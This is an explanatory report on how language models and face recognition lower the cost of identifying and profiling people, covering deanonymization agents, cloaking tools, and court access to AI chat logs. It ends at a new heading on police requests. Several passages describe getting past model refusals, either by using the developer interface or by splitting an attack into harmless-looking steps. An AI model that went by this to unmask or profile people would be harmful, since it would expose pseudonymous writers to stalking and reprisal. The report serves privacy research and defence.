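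## Identifying pseudonymous writers with language models

People who write online under a pseudonym tend to reveal clues to their identity over many posts. One post mentions a city, and another complains about a former employer. A patient investigator could often combine such clues into a name, but few people were worth the time it took. Pseudonymous writers depend on this practical obscurity more than most people do, because the evidence that could identify them is already public.

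Before language models, computers could do some of this work if the clues were structured data, such as ratings. Netflix had published a large set of its customers' film ratings, without names, for a competition to improve its recommendations. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched some of these customers to reviewers on the film website IMDb, whose ratings are public. Their program gave extra weight to obscure films, since two people are less likely to share one by chance. It accepted the best match only if it was clearly better than the runner-up, and a handful of films was often enough to find such a match.

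Trying the attack on one more customer cost almost nothing, but it needed both sites to hold structured tables of films, ratings and dates. Forum posts are free-form text, so someone had to read them and note down the facts before a program could compare anything. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer where people lived, what work they did and how much they earned from their Reddit comments, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Someone still had to find the person who matched those details.

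### An agent with a search engine

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated that step too. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their public profiles. The links told the researchers who the users really were. The experiment then went as follows:

1. A language model summarised each user's posts into a description of the person's career, interests and background.
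2. A model removed names, usernames, web addresses and anything else that led straight to the person, but left in employers and universities.
3. An AI agent that could search the web received the description and had to find the person or give up.

The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67 per cent recall) and named the wrong person 25 times (90 per cent precision). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so all 338 would cost between $338 and $1,352, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, recall was 25 to 52 per cent and precision 72 to 90 per cent. At the lowest recall, a correct identification would cost $4 to $16.

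Lermen and colleagues think a human investigator could need hours to do what the AI agent did in minutes. Suppose a government wants to identify the people behind 100,000 anonymous accounts, and an investigator needs three hours for each. At an FBI agent's pay of $50 an hour, the work would cost $15 million and occupy about 115 investigators for a year. Using the AI agent would cost between $100,000 and $400,000.

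These prices don't include checking the answers. Having a person spend half an hour checking each of the 251 names the agent produced would cost $6,275, or $28 per correct name, several times what the agent itself cost. A prosecutor would have to pay for these checks, but an online mob, or a government that only wants to frighten its critics, may skip them. About one in ten of their accusations would then name someone who didn't write the posts.

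The Hacker News users were also easier to find than most pseudonymous writers. They had published their identities, so they had little reason to be careful about what else they revealed, and the edited descriptions still contained their employers. Lermen and colleagues accept that recall would probably be lower for people who are really hiding. They argue that the rate of wrong answers should stay the same, because an attacker can always give up when the evidence is weak. That is plausible but untested, because they chose for ethical reasons not to try the agent on truly pseudonymous Hacker News or Reddit accounts.

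The researchers tested the agent on one group of people whose names were secret. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. The agent worked on the 33 interviews in which scientists described their past research. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of those names to be right. The other two interviews contradicted something in the named scientist's academic profile. The agent refused or gave up on the remaining 22. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so each identification judged correct cost about $4 to $15, counting the unsuccessful attempts.

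The nine identifications can't be checked against a list of the interviewees' real names, so they are only the researchers' best judgement. The result is more credible because Li had earlier identified six of 24 scientists in the same collection. Both attacks had a strong clue, since scientists publish papers about the projects they describe in interviews.

### Matching one site against another

The agent starts afresh with each person. Lermen and colleagues also built a separate system that compares whole sites, which spreads much of the work over many people. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 active Hacker News users, again after removing direct identifiers. (A stalker or an employer would work in this direction, from a known person to that person's anonymous posts.) They have not released the code, but they describe four steps, which they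 call extract, search, reason and calibrate:

1. To extract the clues, a language model condenses everything a user has written into a short profile.
2. To search, another model turns each profile into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A computer can then quickly find the 100 Hacker News profiles closest to a given LinkedIn profile.
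3. To reason about the candidates, a cheap model reads the 100 profiles and picks the likeliest one, or none. A stronger model then compares that one candidate with the LinkedIn profile in detail.
4. To calibrate the results, the stronger model gives a confidence score, and the attacker discards every match below a chosen score. A higher cut-off leaves fewer matches but also fewer mistakes.

For comparison, they adapted the Netflix attack to use a checklist of 332 facts, such as employers, cities and programming languages. The table shows what share of the 987 people each method found.

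| Method | At 90% precision | At 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four steps | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99 per cent precision, the full system found about 445 people and made four or five mistakes. The Netflix method found one person and searching by embedding found 43, so the reasoning step accounts for most of the gain. Embeddings are good for making a shortlist but bad for picking the right person from it. Two database engineers in Berlin may have almost identical embeddings, and only a closer reading would show that one has twins and the other has never mentioned children.

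The attacker pays for most of the reading only once. If each Hacker News user has written 50,000 tokens, condensing all 89,000 users' posts costs about $445 at the ten cents per million tokens that Patel assumed for camera footage. If each condensed profile is 500 tokens long, reading the shortlist costs half a cent per target, and a detailed comparison by a stronger model might cost another five cents. Excluding the initial $445, each correct identification costs about 12 cents if 45 per cent of attempts succeed. The prices and lengths are guesses, but even if they are ten times too low, the cost per identification is within the range of the web-searching agent.

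### Larger crowds and absent matches

Adding more candidates makes a pseudonymous writer only somewhat harder to identify. At 90 per cent precision, the system found 68 per cent of its targets among 1,000 candidates and 55 per cent among 89,000. By extending the trend, Lermen and colleagues estimate about 45 per cent for a million candidates and 27 per cent for 100 million, though the trend may not hold that far beyond the data. If it does, increasing the pool more than 1,000-fold, from 89,000 to 100 million, would only double the cost of each correct identification. The attacker's fixed cost would rise much more, because it includes collecting and condensing 100 million people's posts.

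In all these tests, the person was certain to be somewhere among the candidates. Most people on LinkedIn probably have no Hacker News account at all, so an attacker also needs a system that knows when to give up. To study this, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and treated the parts as separate accounts. They had 5,000 accounts with a match among the candidates and 5,000 without one. If π is the share of accounts that have a match, then

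precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F),

where T is the share of matchable accounts that the system matches correctly, W is the share that it matches to the wrong person, and F is the share of unmatchable accounts for which it names anybody at all. When matches are rare, nearly everything depends on F.

Lermen and colleagues report that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, the system can find at least 9 per cent of the matches at 90 per cent precision. This is the paper's most alarming claim, but also its weakest. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match. The system would find nine of them, and could make only one false match among the other 999,900 accounts to keep its precision at 90 per cent. The test used 5,000 accounts without a match, which is too few to measure an error rate of one in a million. Even with no mistakes on those 5,000, the true error rate could be as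 high as 0.06 per cent, which would mean about 600 false matches for every nine correct ones. Lermen and colleagues call their conclusion about such rare matches a conjecture.

### Naming the writer of a single text

Some of the models' success might have come from memory, since they had probably seen Hacker News and Reddit in training. Lermen and colleagues replied that memory could not explain everything, because giving the models more time to reason improved the results. They added that people whose posts are in the training data are at risk either way. By the end of 2026, models could identify many writers from memory alone.

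Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked models to name the writer of a single text without web search or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of 55 per cent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their writers' names had ever been public, so the model must have recognised the reviewers from what it had learned about them elsewhere. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving the model the conference's public list of reviewers raised its success rate from 55 to 76 per cent.

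Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier. A username is not the writer's real name, and Reddit already shows it above each comment. But the result matters for people who post something sensitive from a second account, because a model may recognise them as the writer of the first. Fable 5.2's stated confidence also gave some indication of when its answers were right. On the public texts, it stated a confidence of 25 per cent or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those were right.

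An AI company has already paid the fixed cost of this attack by training the model. Desai and colleagues put the cost of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 texts for a related task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Sol named 22 per cent of the ICML reviewers, so if naming the writer costs about the same per text, each correct name would cost about 12 cents. Fable 5.2 costs more to run but succeeds more than twice as often.

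The attack works mainly on people who write a lot. Fable 5.2 recognised 69 per cent of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit community over the past year, but only 13 per cent of those by users with 50 posts or fewer and 2 per cent of those by users with none. It never correctly named ICML reviewers whom it rated as completely unfamiliar. More computing helps when a writer is slightly familiar to the model. On such accounts, Fable 5.2 was right 8 per cent of the time at its lowest reasoning effort and 38 per cent at its highest. An attacker can therefore use more computing to identify an important target, as long as the model has seen at least a little of that person's work.

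### From a name to a dossier

Once a watcher has a name, the next cost is researching the person. *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes a dossier from sources anyone can query online. 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the research, says that about 140 volunteers agreed to let the agent investigate them. The average dossier was 12,800 words long and cost about $100. The agent decoded one volunteer's street and house number from a family email domain, and it worked out from two overlapping timelines that another had been unfaithful. It also found some volunteers' anonymous accounts.

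Unlike the February paper, the study directly compared the agent with people. Three professional investigators, who were allowed to use AI tools, answered questions about seven volunteers, spending about four hours on each case. They got 55 per cent right at an average cost of $284 per volunteer. The agent reached the same score for $16, and 78 per cent for $70. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian news site, points out that the group was small and that the investigators couldn't interview witnesses or visit places, as they normally would.

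The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce a comparable dossier, which would cost $2,160 at the investigators' average rate of $72 an hour. An agency with $100 million could afford about 46,000 dossiers by hand, or a million by machine at $100 each. Machine-made dossiers on 300 million Americans would still cost $30 billion, which is too much to watch everybody yet. But an agency could afford them for every journalist, or for everyone who signed a petition, and the price of AI is falling.

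Of the volunteers who assessed their dossiers, 97 per cent found at least one error. In a close check of 20 dossiers, about 3 per cent of the statements were false. One dossier listed a family cat, which had its own Facebook page, as the volunteer's sister. Another contained a false claim that a volunteer had exaggerated professional achievements. A reader who has found hundreds of accurate details in the same document may well believe that claim.

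### Restricting the data and the models

Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites make it harder to copy users' posts in bulk by limiting how fast anyone can download user data, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk exports, but they haven't measured how well these measures would work. Download limits would slow an attacker who wants many users' histories much more than one who wants a single person's. Suppose a site lets each account read 1,000 pages a day, and an average user's history fills ten pages. One account could copy one person's history in a few minutes, but would need nearly two and a half years to copy 89,000 histories. With 100 accounts working together, copying all 89,000 would take nine days.

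Such limits therefore raise the fixed cost of building a pool of candidates but do little to protect someone the attacker has already chosen. They also can't recall copies people have already made or text AI companies have already used for training. They would also hinder honest users, because researchers, archivists and volunteers who write tools for moderators copy sites in bulk too.

AI companies could have their models refuse to identify people. Desai and colleagues found that the refusal rate depends heavily on the interface. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but for only 14 of the same comments through the interface that developers use to build their own software. An attacker would use the developer interface. Even the higher rate, about 26 per cent, would raise the cost per correct identification by only about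 a third, assuming that the refused comments were no easier to attribute than the rest.

Stricter refusals might work against an attacker who just asks who wrote a text, because the models best at this belong to companies that can change them. The one open-weight model in the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, named only 5 per cent of the ICML reviewers. Refusals are much less promising against the four-step system, and Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about them because each step looks like ordinary work, such as summarising a profile or ranking a list. Li had already got past one model's safeguards by dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks.

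Research on fraud suggests that refusals by the leading companies may help only until open models are good enough to identify writers. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) tested whether AI agents could run romance scams. The leading models' safeguards prevented them from doing so, and very small models weren't capable enough, but medium-sized open models did the work for less than a tenth of the cost of human scammers.

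Companies can also look for misuse after the fact. A customer who asks about 10,000 strangers should stand out, and each target adds to the risk of losing the account, much as each target adds to a spyware company's risk of having its exploits discovered. A jealous former partner who asks about one person is hard to tell from someone checking a landlord. To catch either kind of misuse, the company has to inspect its customers' conversations, which many customers won't want.

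According to 爱范儿, 42 per cent of the people who had seen their own dossiers thought that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14 per cent thought that they should usually help. Journalists and fraud investigators have good reasons to request such profiles, and a blanket refusal would make their work harder too.

### What writers can do themselves

A writer can ask an AI model to rewrite a text before posting it. Desai and colleagues tested this by having Google's Gemini 4 Argon disguise the writer's style while keeping the meaning, then asking models to name the writers of the new versions. The last column of the table shows the success rate on the original texts divided by the rate on the rewritten ones, which is the factor by which the attacker's cost per correct name rises.

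| Texts | Model naming the writer | Original | Rewritten | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 41% | 15% | 2.7 times |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% | 1.6 times |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% | 1.2 times |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% | 1.1 times |

None of these increases would stop an attacker who pays a few cents per attempt. Rewriting changes a text's style but not its content, so a paper on an unusual problem still points to the few people who work on it. Rewriting protects well-known writers least. Of 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 knew very well, it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. Rewriting costs the user very little, but if everyone on a forum does it, the posts will all sound as if one person wrote them.

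Letting AI write the whole text may hide the writer better. Among public peer reviews that a detector labelled as AI-generated, models named the reviewer 1 to 4 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for Opus 5.5 on the other reviews. Reviewers who rely on AI may be less well known, which could explain some of the difference. An editor who asked for an expert's opinion could also reasonably object to a review written by AI.

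Removing revealing facts works better when the reader doesn't need them. Maier's *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) describes an experiment in which 15 programs searched medical reports for identifying details so that hospitals could replace those details. Maier, one of the researchers, concludes, with many qualifications, that with enough such detectors, sharing clinical text "has become very safe". Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even the best models had trouble identifying people in anonymised court decisions. A hospital can check each document and cut whatever it likes before releasing it, but someone asking a forum for advice about a rare illness and a difficult employer has to mention both.

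Keeping separate accounts for separate subjects costs no money and can work well, but it takes discipline. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who wrote about films in both a general forum and a specialised one, and treated the two sets of posts as different accounts. They gave the system only the films and the users' opinions of them. At 90 per cent precision, it linked 3 per cent of the users who had discussed one film in both places, but 48 per cent of those who had discussed ten or more. When the system could use everything that people had written, as in the test with the histories a year apart, it linked a third of the accounts at 99 per cent precision. A new username therefore doesn't help much if the writer goes on talking about the same things. (People who split their accounts on purpose might be more careful than people whom researchers split afterwards.)

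Using a new account for a single sensitive post is even safer, because it gives an attacker little text to compare. But the account has no reputation, and many forums restrict or distrust new ones.

Planting false clues had almost no effect in the only case tested so far. One volunteer in the dossier study thanked an invented girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements and changed a birth year, a home town and some internship dates online. The agent cross-checked the details and noted in the dossier that the volunteer was practising deliberate "light obfuscation". Only the invented girlfriend made any difference, adding 5 per cent to the cost of the investigation.

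Deleting old posts hides them from an agent that searches the live web, unless somebody has kept a copy. It may also keep them out of the training data for future models. It can't remove what existing models have learned, and it spoils old discussions for everyone who took part in them.

Posting less has the clearest effect, as the figures for Reddit users show, but it is hard to recommend. A person would have to stay nearly silent to get from 69 per cent down to 2 per cent, and people who have already written thousands of posts can't undo them. The users most at risk also answer most of the other users' questions.

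## Face recognition and altered photographs

When people post pictures of themselves under their own names, others can use those pictures to identify them wherever they are caught on camera. A photograph of a stranger used to be of little use unless somebody recognised the face, but a computer can now compare it with billions of online pictures in seconds. Since 2020, researchers have offered software that people can use at home as a defence. It alters a picture enough to mislead face recognition, but too slightly for friends to notice.

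### What one more face costs

Face recognition systems generally work in four steps:

1. A detector finds the face in a picture and marks five points on it: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.
2. Software turns, scales and crops the picture so that these points always fall in the same places.
3. A neural network trained on many labelled pictures turns the result into an embedding, a vector of perhaps 512 numbers that is similar for all pictures of the same person.
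4. The system compares the vector with those in its gallery, a stored collection of faces, and returns the closest matches.

Moritz College of Law (2023) gives a similar account of Clearview AI, an American company that copied its gallery from social media and sells searches to the police. The owner of a gallery pays once to copy the pictures and convert them. At an assumed 1,000 faces a second on a graphics processor that rents for $2 an hour, converting 70 billion pictures would cost about $39,000. To search for another person, the system converts one picture and looks for its nearest neighbours, which probably costs well under a cent.

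Retail prices are not much higher. PimEyes is a face search engine that anyone can use. PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* advertises results from "billions of images" in less than five seconds, and Tools for Humans' *PimEyes review* gives the number as 3.5 billion. TechShark lists the basic plan at $29.99 a month, with a limit of 25 searches a day. In November 2025 the company raised the limit to 75 without raising the price, according to PimEyes' *News & Updates* (2025). That cut the lowest possible cost of a search from four cents to 1.3 cents. With five subscriptions, somebody could search for every face in a crowd of 10,000 within a month for $150.

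Clearview's gallery held three billion pictures in early 2020 and 50 billion by June 2024, when The Record's *Law enforcement searches of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year* reported that police were running two million searches a year. The company now claims more than 70 billion pictures, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI*. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project records that the immigration agency ICE signed a $9.2 million contract with Clearview in September 2025. In 2026 Customs and Border Protection (CBP) agreed to buy 15 one-year licences, according to *CBP Signs $225,000 Sole-Source Deal With Clearview AI for Facial Recognition*.

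Each CBP licence therefore costs $15,000. That comes to $3 per search for an analyst who runs 20 searches every working day, or 30 cents for one who runs 200. Checking the results costs more. Even if the system wrongly matched only one picture in a billion, a search of 70 billion would bring up 70 strangers. CBP says it takes no enforcement action on a match alone, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI*. Ten minutes of checking at an FBI agent's pay would cost about $8. AI may soon cut that cost too. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) reports that Clearview has a prototype that could follow a match with automated research on the person's background and associates.

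On the street, agents have much less time to check. ICE and CBP officers use an app called Mobile Fortify, which scans a person's face and shows who they are and whether they have been ordered to leave the country. It searches government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). According to an internal document that 404 Media obtained, people can't decline a scan, and the government keeps the pictures for 15 years, including those of American citizens. Vanderbilt Law School notes that the Department of Homeland Security told The Washington Post that strict limits govern the app's use. Cox (2026), in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that the app had made mistakes and that ICE planned to give a similar one to possibly more than 1,000 local police agencies.

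### How Fawkes alters a photograph

In *Fawkes*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) presented a free program of the same name that adds what they called a "cloak" to a picture:

1. The program looks through a public collection of faces and picks a person whose vectors are very different from the user's.
2. For each of the user's pictures x, it looks for small pixel changes δ that move the picture's vector towards that of a picture t of the other person. If Φ is the network that produces the vectors, the program minimises the distance between Φ(x + δ) and Φ(t) while keeping the visible change below a set limit.
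3. The user posts only the cloaked pictures, and removes their name from any ordinary ones that friends have posted.

A watcher who copies the cloaked pictures stores the user's name with the wrong vectors. When a street camera takes an ordinary picture of the user, that picture's vector is closer to somebody else's, so the system returns the wrong name.

In the experiments, Fawkes protected users every time if the watcher used the same network as the program. If the watcher used a different one, protection was at least 95 per cent, as long as Fawkes made its cloaks with a network trained to withstand small changes. The researchers also tested commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. They uploaded 50 cloaked pictures of one team member, and none of the services recognised that person in any of 32 uncloaked pictures. A simpler cloak worked every time against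 Microsoft's service, but only 34 per cent of the time against Amazon's and never against Face++.

These figures assume that the watcher has only cloaked pictures. If half the pictures were uncloaked, Fawkes could still protect the user more than 80 per cent of the time, but only with a second, fake identity. Few people control every picture of themselves, since friends, employers and newspapers post them too.

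Shan and colleagues designed Fawkes to hinder a watcher who wants to recognise many people. They noted that a watcher could hire a private investigator to track one particular person. Fawkes was therefore meant to raise the per-target cost of identifying cloaked users from a fraction of a cent to the price of an investigator's time.

### Retraining and waiting

In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on about 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each test, they cloaked every picture of one celebrity that the watcher could collect, and the recogniser then had to name that person in new, uncloaked pictures. The table gives averages over 20 celebrities.

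| How the person altered the pictures | Recogniser | How often it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | WebFace | 8% |
| Fawkes or LowKey | WebFace | 55–77% |
| Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M | 100% |
| Half with Fawkes 0.3, half with Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M | 6% |
| LowKey | CLIP, adapted to faces | 16% |

The cloaks worked well against some recognisers, but the researchers found two ways to defeat them. One was to retrain a recogniser, WebFace, to treat the cloaked and original versions of a picture alike. Because the cloaking tools were public, the researchers could run them on pictures of 265 other celebrities and use the results for training. Afterwards, WebFace failed no more often on cloaked users than on anyone else. The retraining took 500 steps of 32 pictures each, which is very little computation.

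A recogniser that resists cloaks may be slightly less accurate on uncloaked photographs. To avoid this, the researchers ran the most accurate recogniser first and used the resistant one only when the first result had low confidence, which happened with fewer than 2 per cent of uncloaked photographs. If both recognisers cost the same to run, adding the second would raise the average cost of searching for an uncloaked person by less than 2 per cent.

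In the cost model, retraining is a small fixed cost that covers everyone who uses the same tool, much as one Logjam table covered every server that shared a prime. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggested that a tool with a secret random element for each user might prevent this, but nobody had designed one.

The other way to defeat cloaks was to wait for better recognition models. Fawkes 1.0, released in April 2021, failed against MagFace, a recogniser published the month before. LowKey came out in January 2021, the same month as CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. Once the researchers had adapted CLIP to faces, it failed on LowKey's users 16 per cent of the time, about twice its rate for ordinary pictures. Neither MagFace nor CLIP had been trained against cloaks.

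They also measured how quickly such alterations stop working, using pictures of everyday objects. They altered the pictures until a group of four models from 2015 never included the right answer in its top five guesses. Another 2015 model still included it 36 per cent of the time, and a 2020 model did so 86 per cent of the time.

Once somebody has copied a posted picture, the person who posted it can't change that copy, but the watcher can keep trying new recognisers on it. A better cloak doesn't protect pictures already copied, just as a new cipher doesn't protect messages already recorded. In the test with two versions of Fawkes, version 1.0 defeated Celeb1M completely, but not when half of the person's pictures had the older cloak. Because a recogniser can match a face at 30 with pictures taken at 20, a cloak would have to withstand about ten years of progress in face recognition. At the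 assumed prices, a watcher who had kept the originals could run all 70 billion through a new recogniser for $39,000, less than CBP pays for three licences.

Cloaking already comes too late for many people, because a single uncloaked picture can be enough to undo the protection. A watcher could also use only pictures posted before the first cloaking tools appeared. A detector picked out cloaked pictures with 99.8 per cent precision and recall, so cloaking could itself draw the police's attention. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worried most about people who would otherwise have posted nothing but might now trust the software and post.

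The experiments had limits. The celebrity pictures were tidier than most of what a watcher would find online, and only one person cloaked their photos at a time. But the experiments also counted only the recogniser's top match, while a detective might look through 50 matches.

### Newer cloaks

Researchers have kept improving the tools. *FaceCloak*, described in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026), needs only one picture of the user. From that picture, it generates varied artificial pictures of the user and learns a single mask that the user can add to any photograph. Its developers report good results on ten recognisers in a comparison with 29 other methods. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) describes a cloak trained against a program that tries to restore the original face. This training makes the cloak more resistant to the restoration methods the researchers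 tried, but a watcher may invent others.

Such results may overstate how well the methods work. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) examined how 13 research teams had tested their methods. Papers in the field often report protection above 90 per cent, but most of the teams had given the recogniser the whole photograph or a rough crop around the face. Real systems align the face first, as in step 2 above, which resamples the image and weakens many alterations. Parlayıcı and colleagues tested two methods, a standard one and their own earlier one, on three modern recognisers, then redesigned both to allow for alignment. The table shows how often an altered picture no longer matched the original.

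| Method | Usual test | With the face aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Standard, redesigned | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Their own | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| Their own, redesigned | 93.0% | 83.9% |

Protection was similarly poor against commercial services. The usual test suggested that the standard method would protect 72 per cent of pictures, but it protected 13 per cent against Face++ and 8 per cent against Amazon's service.

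The redesigned methods are an improvement, but a watcher needs only one match to identify someone. If a person has ten altered pictures, each with an independent 83.9 per cent chance of escaping recognition, all ten escape only about 17 per cent of the time. The true odds could be better, because the test allowed about one false match in 100. At that rate, a search of 70 billion pictures would return about 700 million pictures of other people. A large system has to be stricter, so more altered pictures would escape. But nobody can yet test whether a picture altered in 2026 will escape the recognisers of 2030.

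People can also alter their faces instead of their pictures. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) presents coloured patterns to wear on the face. In simulations, the patterns greatly reduced the accuracy of every recogniser tested, and they gave promising results on real people. Wearers can change the pattern when a new recogniser appears, but they lose this advantage if the camera's owner keeps the footage and searches it again later. A painted face also attracts attention in the street.

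### Acting on the gallery

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people need legislation rather than better cloaks. Deleting a gallery would protect everyone in it, including people who posted their pictures years ago and don't know about Fawkes. The police would again have to show a suspect's picture to people who might recognize it, and pay for that work each time. Google did something similar with location data when it moved people's records onto their phones.

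Fines have not made each search more expensive, because a fine is a fixed cost. Italy fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, when its gallery held 20 billion pictures, according to IAPP (2022). That is a tenth of a cent per picture, and the gallery has more than tripled since. In *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech report on Clearview and PimEyes, Vlačihová treats Clearview as a test of whether Europe can enforce its data protection law, and finds that enforcement is going badly.

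Clearview seems to fear deletion more than fines. Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company is still contesting a British fine, arguing that its technology doesn't monitor anyone's behaviour, and says that an order to delete data could end its business. This claim is plausible because customers pay for the gallery, though a company has reason to exaggerate the harm that a regulator might do to it. But the pictures would still be online, and another company could copy them to build a new gallery, so a regulator would have to keep enforcing the rule.

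The European Union has banned certain kinds of face database since February 2025. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"), reports that PimEyes has carried on, that the responsible German regulator is saying little, and that the German government is itself trying to get around the ban.

Consent laws can impose a cost for each person. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting their face scans, and lets people sue for at least $1,000 if a company breaks the rule. For 12 million residents, that would come to $12 billion, far more than any of these fines. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this law, and in the 2022 settlement the company agreed to stop offering its gallery to most private businesses in the United States, though it could still offer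 it to the police. Its clients had once included Walmart and the NBA, according to Fortune (2020).

Local bans on police use are easier to evade. Officers in departments with bans have repeatedly asked nearby departments to run searches for them, according to an article from The Record that Hack Liberty reposted. When a search takes seconds, running one for another department takes almost no effort.

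Deleting the galleries would also end some beneficial uses of face recognition. Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that the software had helped federal agents rescue children from sexual abuse, as Biometric Update reported. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted six accounts to look for missing people. A law could preserve such uses by requiring a judge's approval for each search. The paperwork would force the police to reserve face recognition for their most serious cases, as a warrant rule would for Section 702 searches.

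The measures against companies don't affect the government's own galleries. Cloaking can't help with these either, because the pictures in them don't come from social media. The ICE Out of Our Faces Act, which Democrats introduced in Congress in February 2026, would ban ICE and CBP from using face recognition and make them delete the data they have collected with it.

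## AI assistants that process private conversations

The company behind an AI assistant often has a user's name, along with whatever that person has asked about an illness, a marriage or a quarrel at work. End-to-end encryption stops a messaging company from reading what its users send each other, but an assistant has to process the unencrypted text of a question to answer it. Most assistants run on the company's own servers, so the company can usually read the question, and so can anyone who breaks into those servers or gets a court order.

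AI services differ in how long they keep conversations. OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations until the user deletes them, and normally erases deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. In 2025, Anthropic raised its limit from 30 days to five years for users who let it train on their chats. At that time, Google's Gemini deleted chats after 18 months by default, but kept chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. Courts can override any of these retention terms.

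### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they want to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to keep all output that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*). Willison points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the output that business customers receive through OpenAI's programming interface.

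OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al Entry 598* (2025) that a court order to retain ChatGPT conversation logs prevented it from honouring the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users. According to the U.S. District Court's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (2025), it also argued that deleted conversations could add little because it was already keeping "tens of billions of conversations". Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*). The order stopped applying to new chats in late September.

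The news organisations also wanted to read some of the conversations. They first asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). OpenAI later resisted handing over even those, arguing that 99.99 per cent were irrelevant to the case, which would leave only about 2,000 relevant conversations. It proposed to find these itself, but Wang refused, and Stein agreed with Wang and rejected the privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

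OpenAI drew the 20 million conversations at random from those between December 2022 and November 2024, excluding business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). If it drew them from 20 billion, a user with 500 of those conversations would have a 39 per cent chance of having at least one in the sample.

OpenAI removed names and other private details from 20 million ChatGPT conversations before news organisations could search them. Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* reported that the organisations may not copy anything that isn't directly relevant. These restrictions matter because a language model could read all 20 million conversations for $2,000, assuming 1,000 tokens per conversation and a price of ten cents per million tokens. Removing names also protects people less than it used to, since AI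 agents have identified scientists from edited interviews about their work.

A single user can sometimes block access to their records in court. The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) describes a New York case in which Justice Rhonda Fischer blocked a subpoena for one person's ChatGPT records because that person had used ChatGPT to prepare for the lawsuit. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses their data in a civil case, where the law allows. But people whose conversations are in a random sample of 20 million probably don't know it, so they can't easily object.

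### Requests from the police

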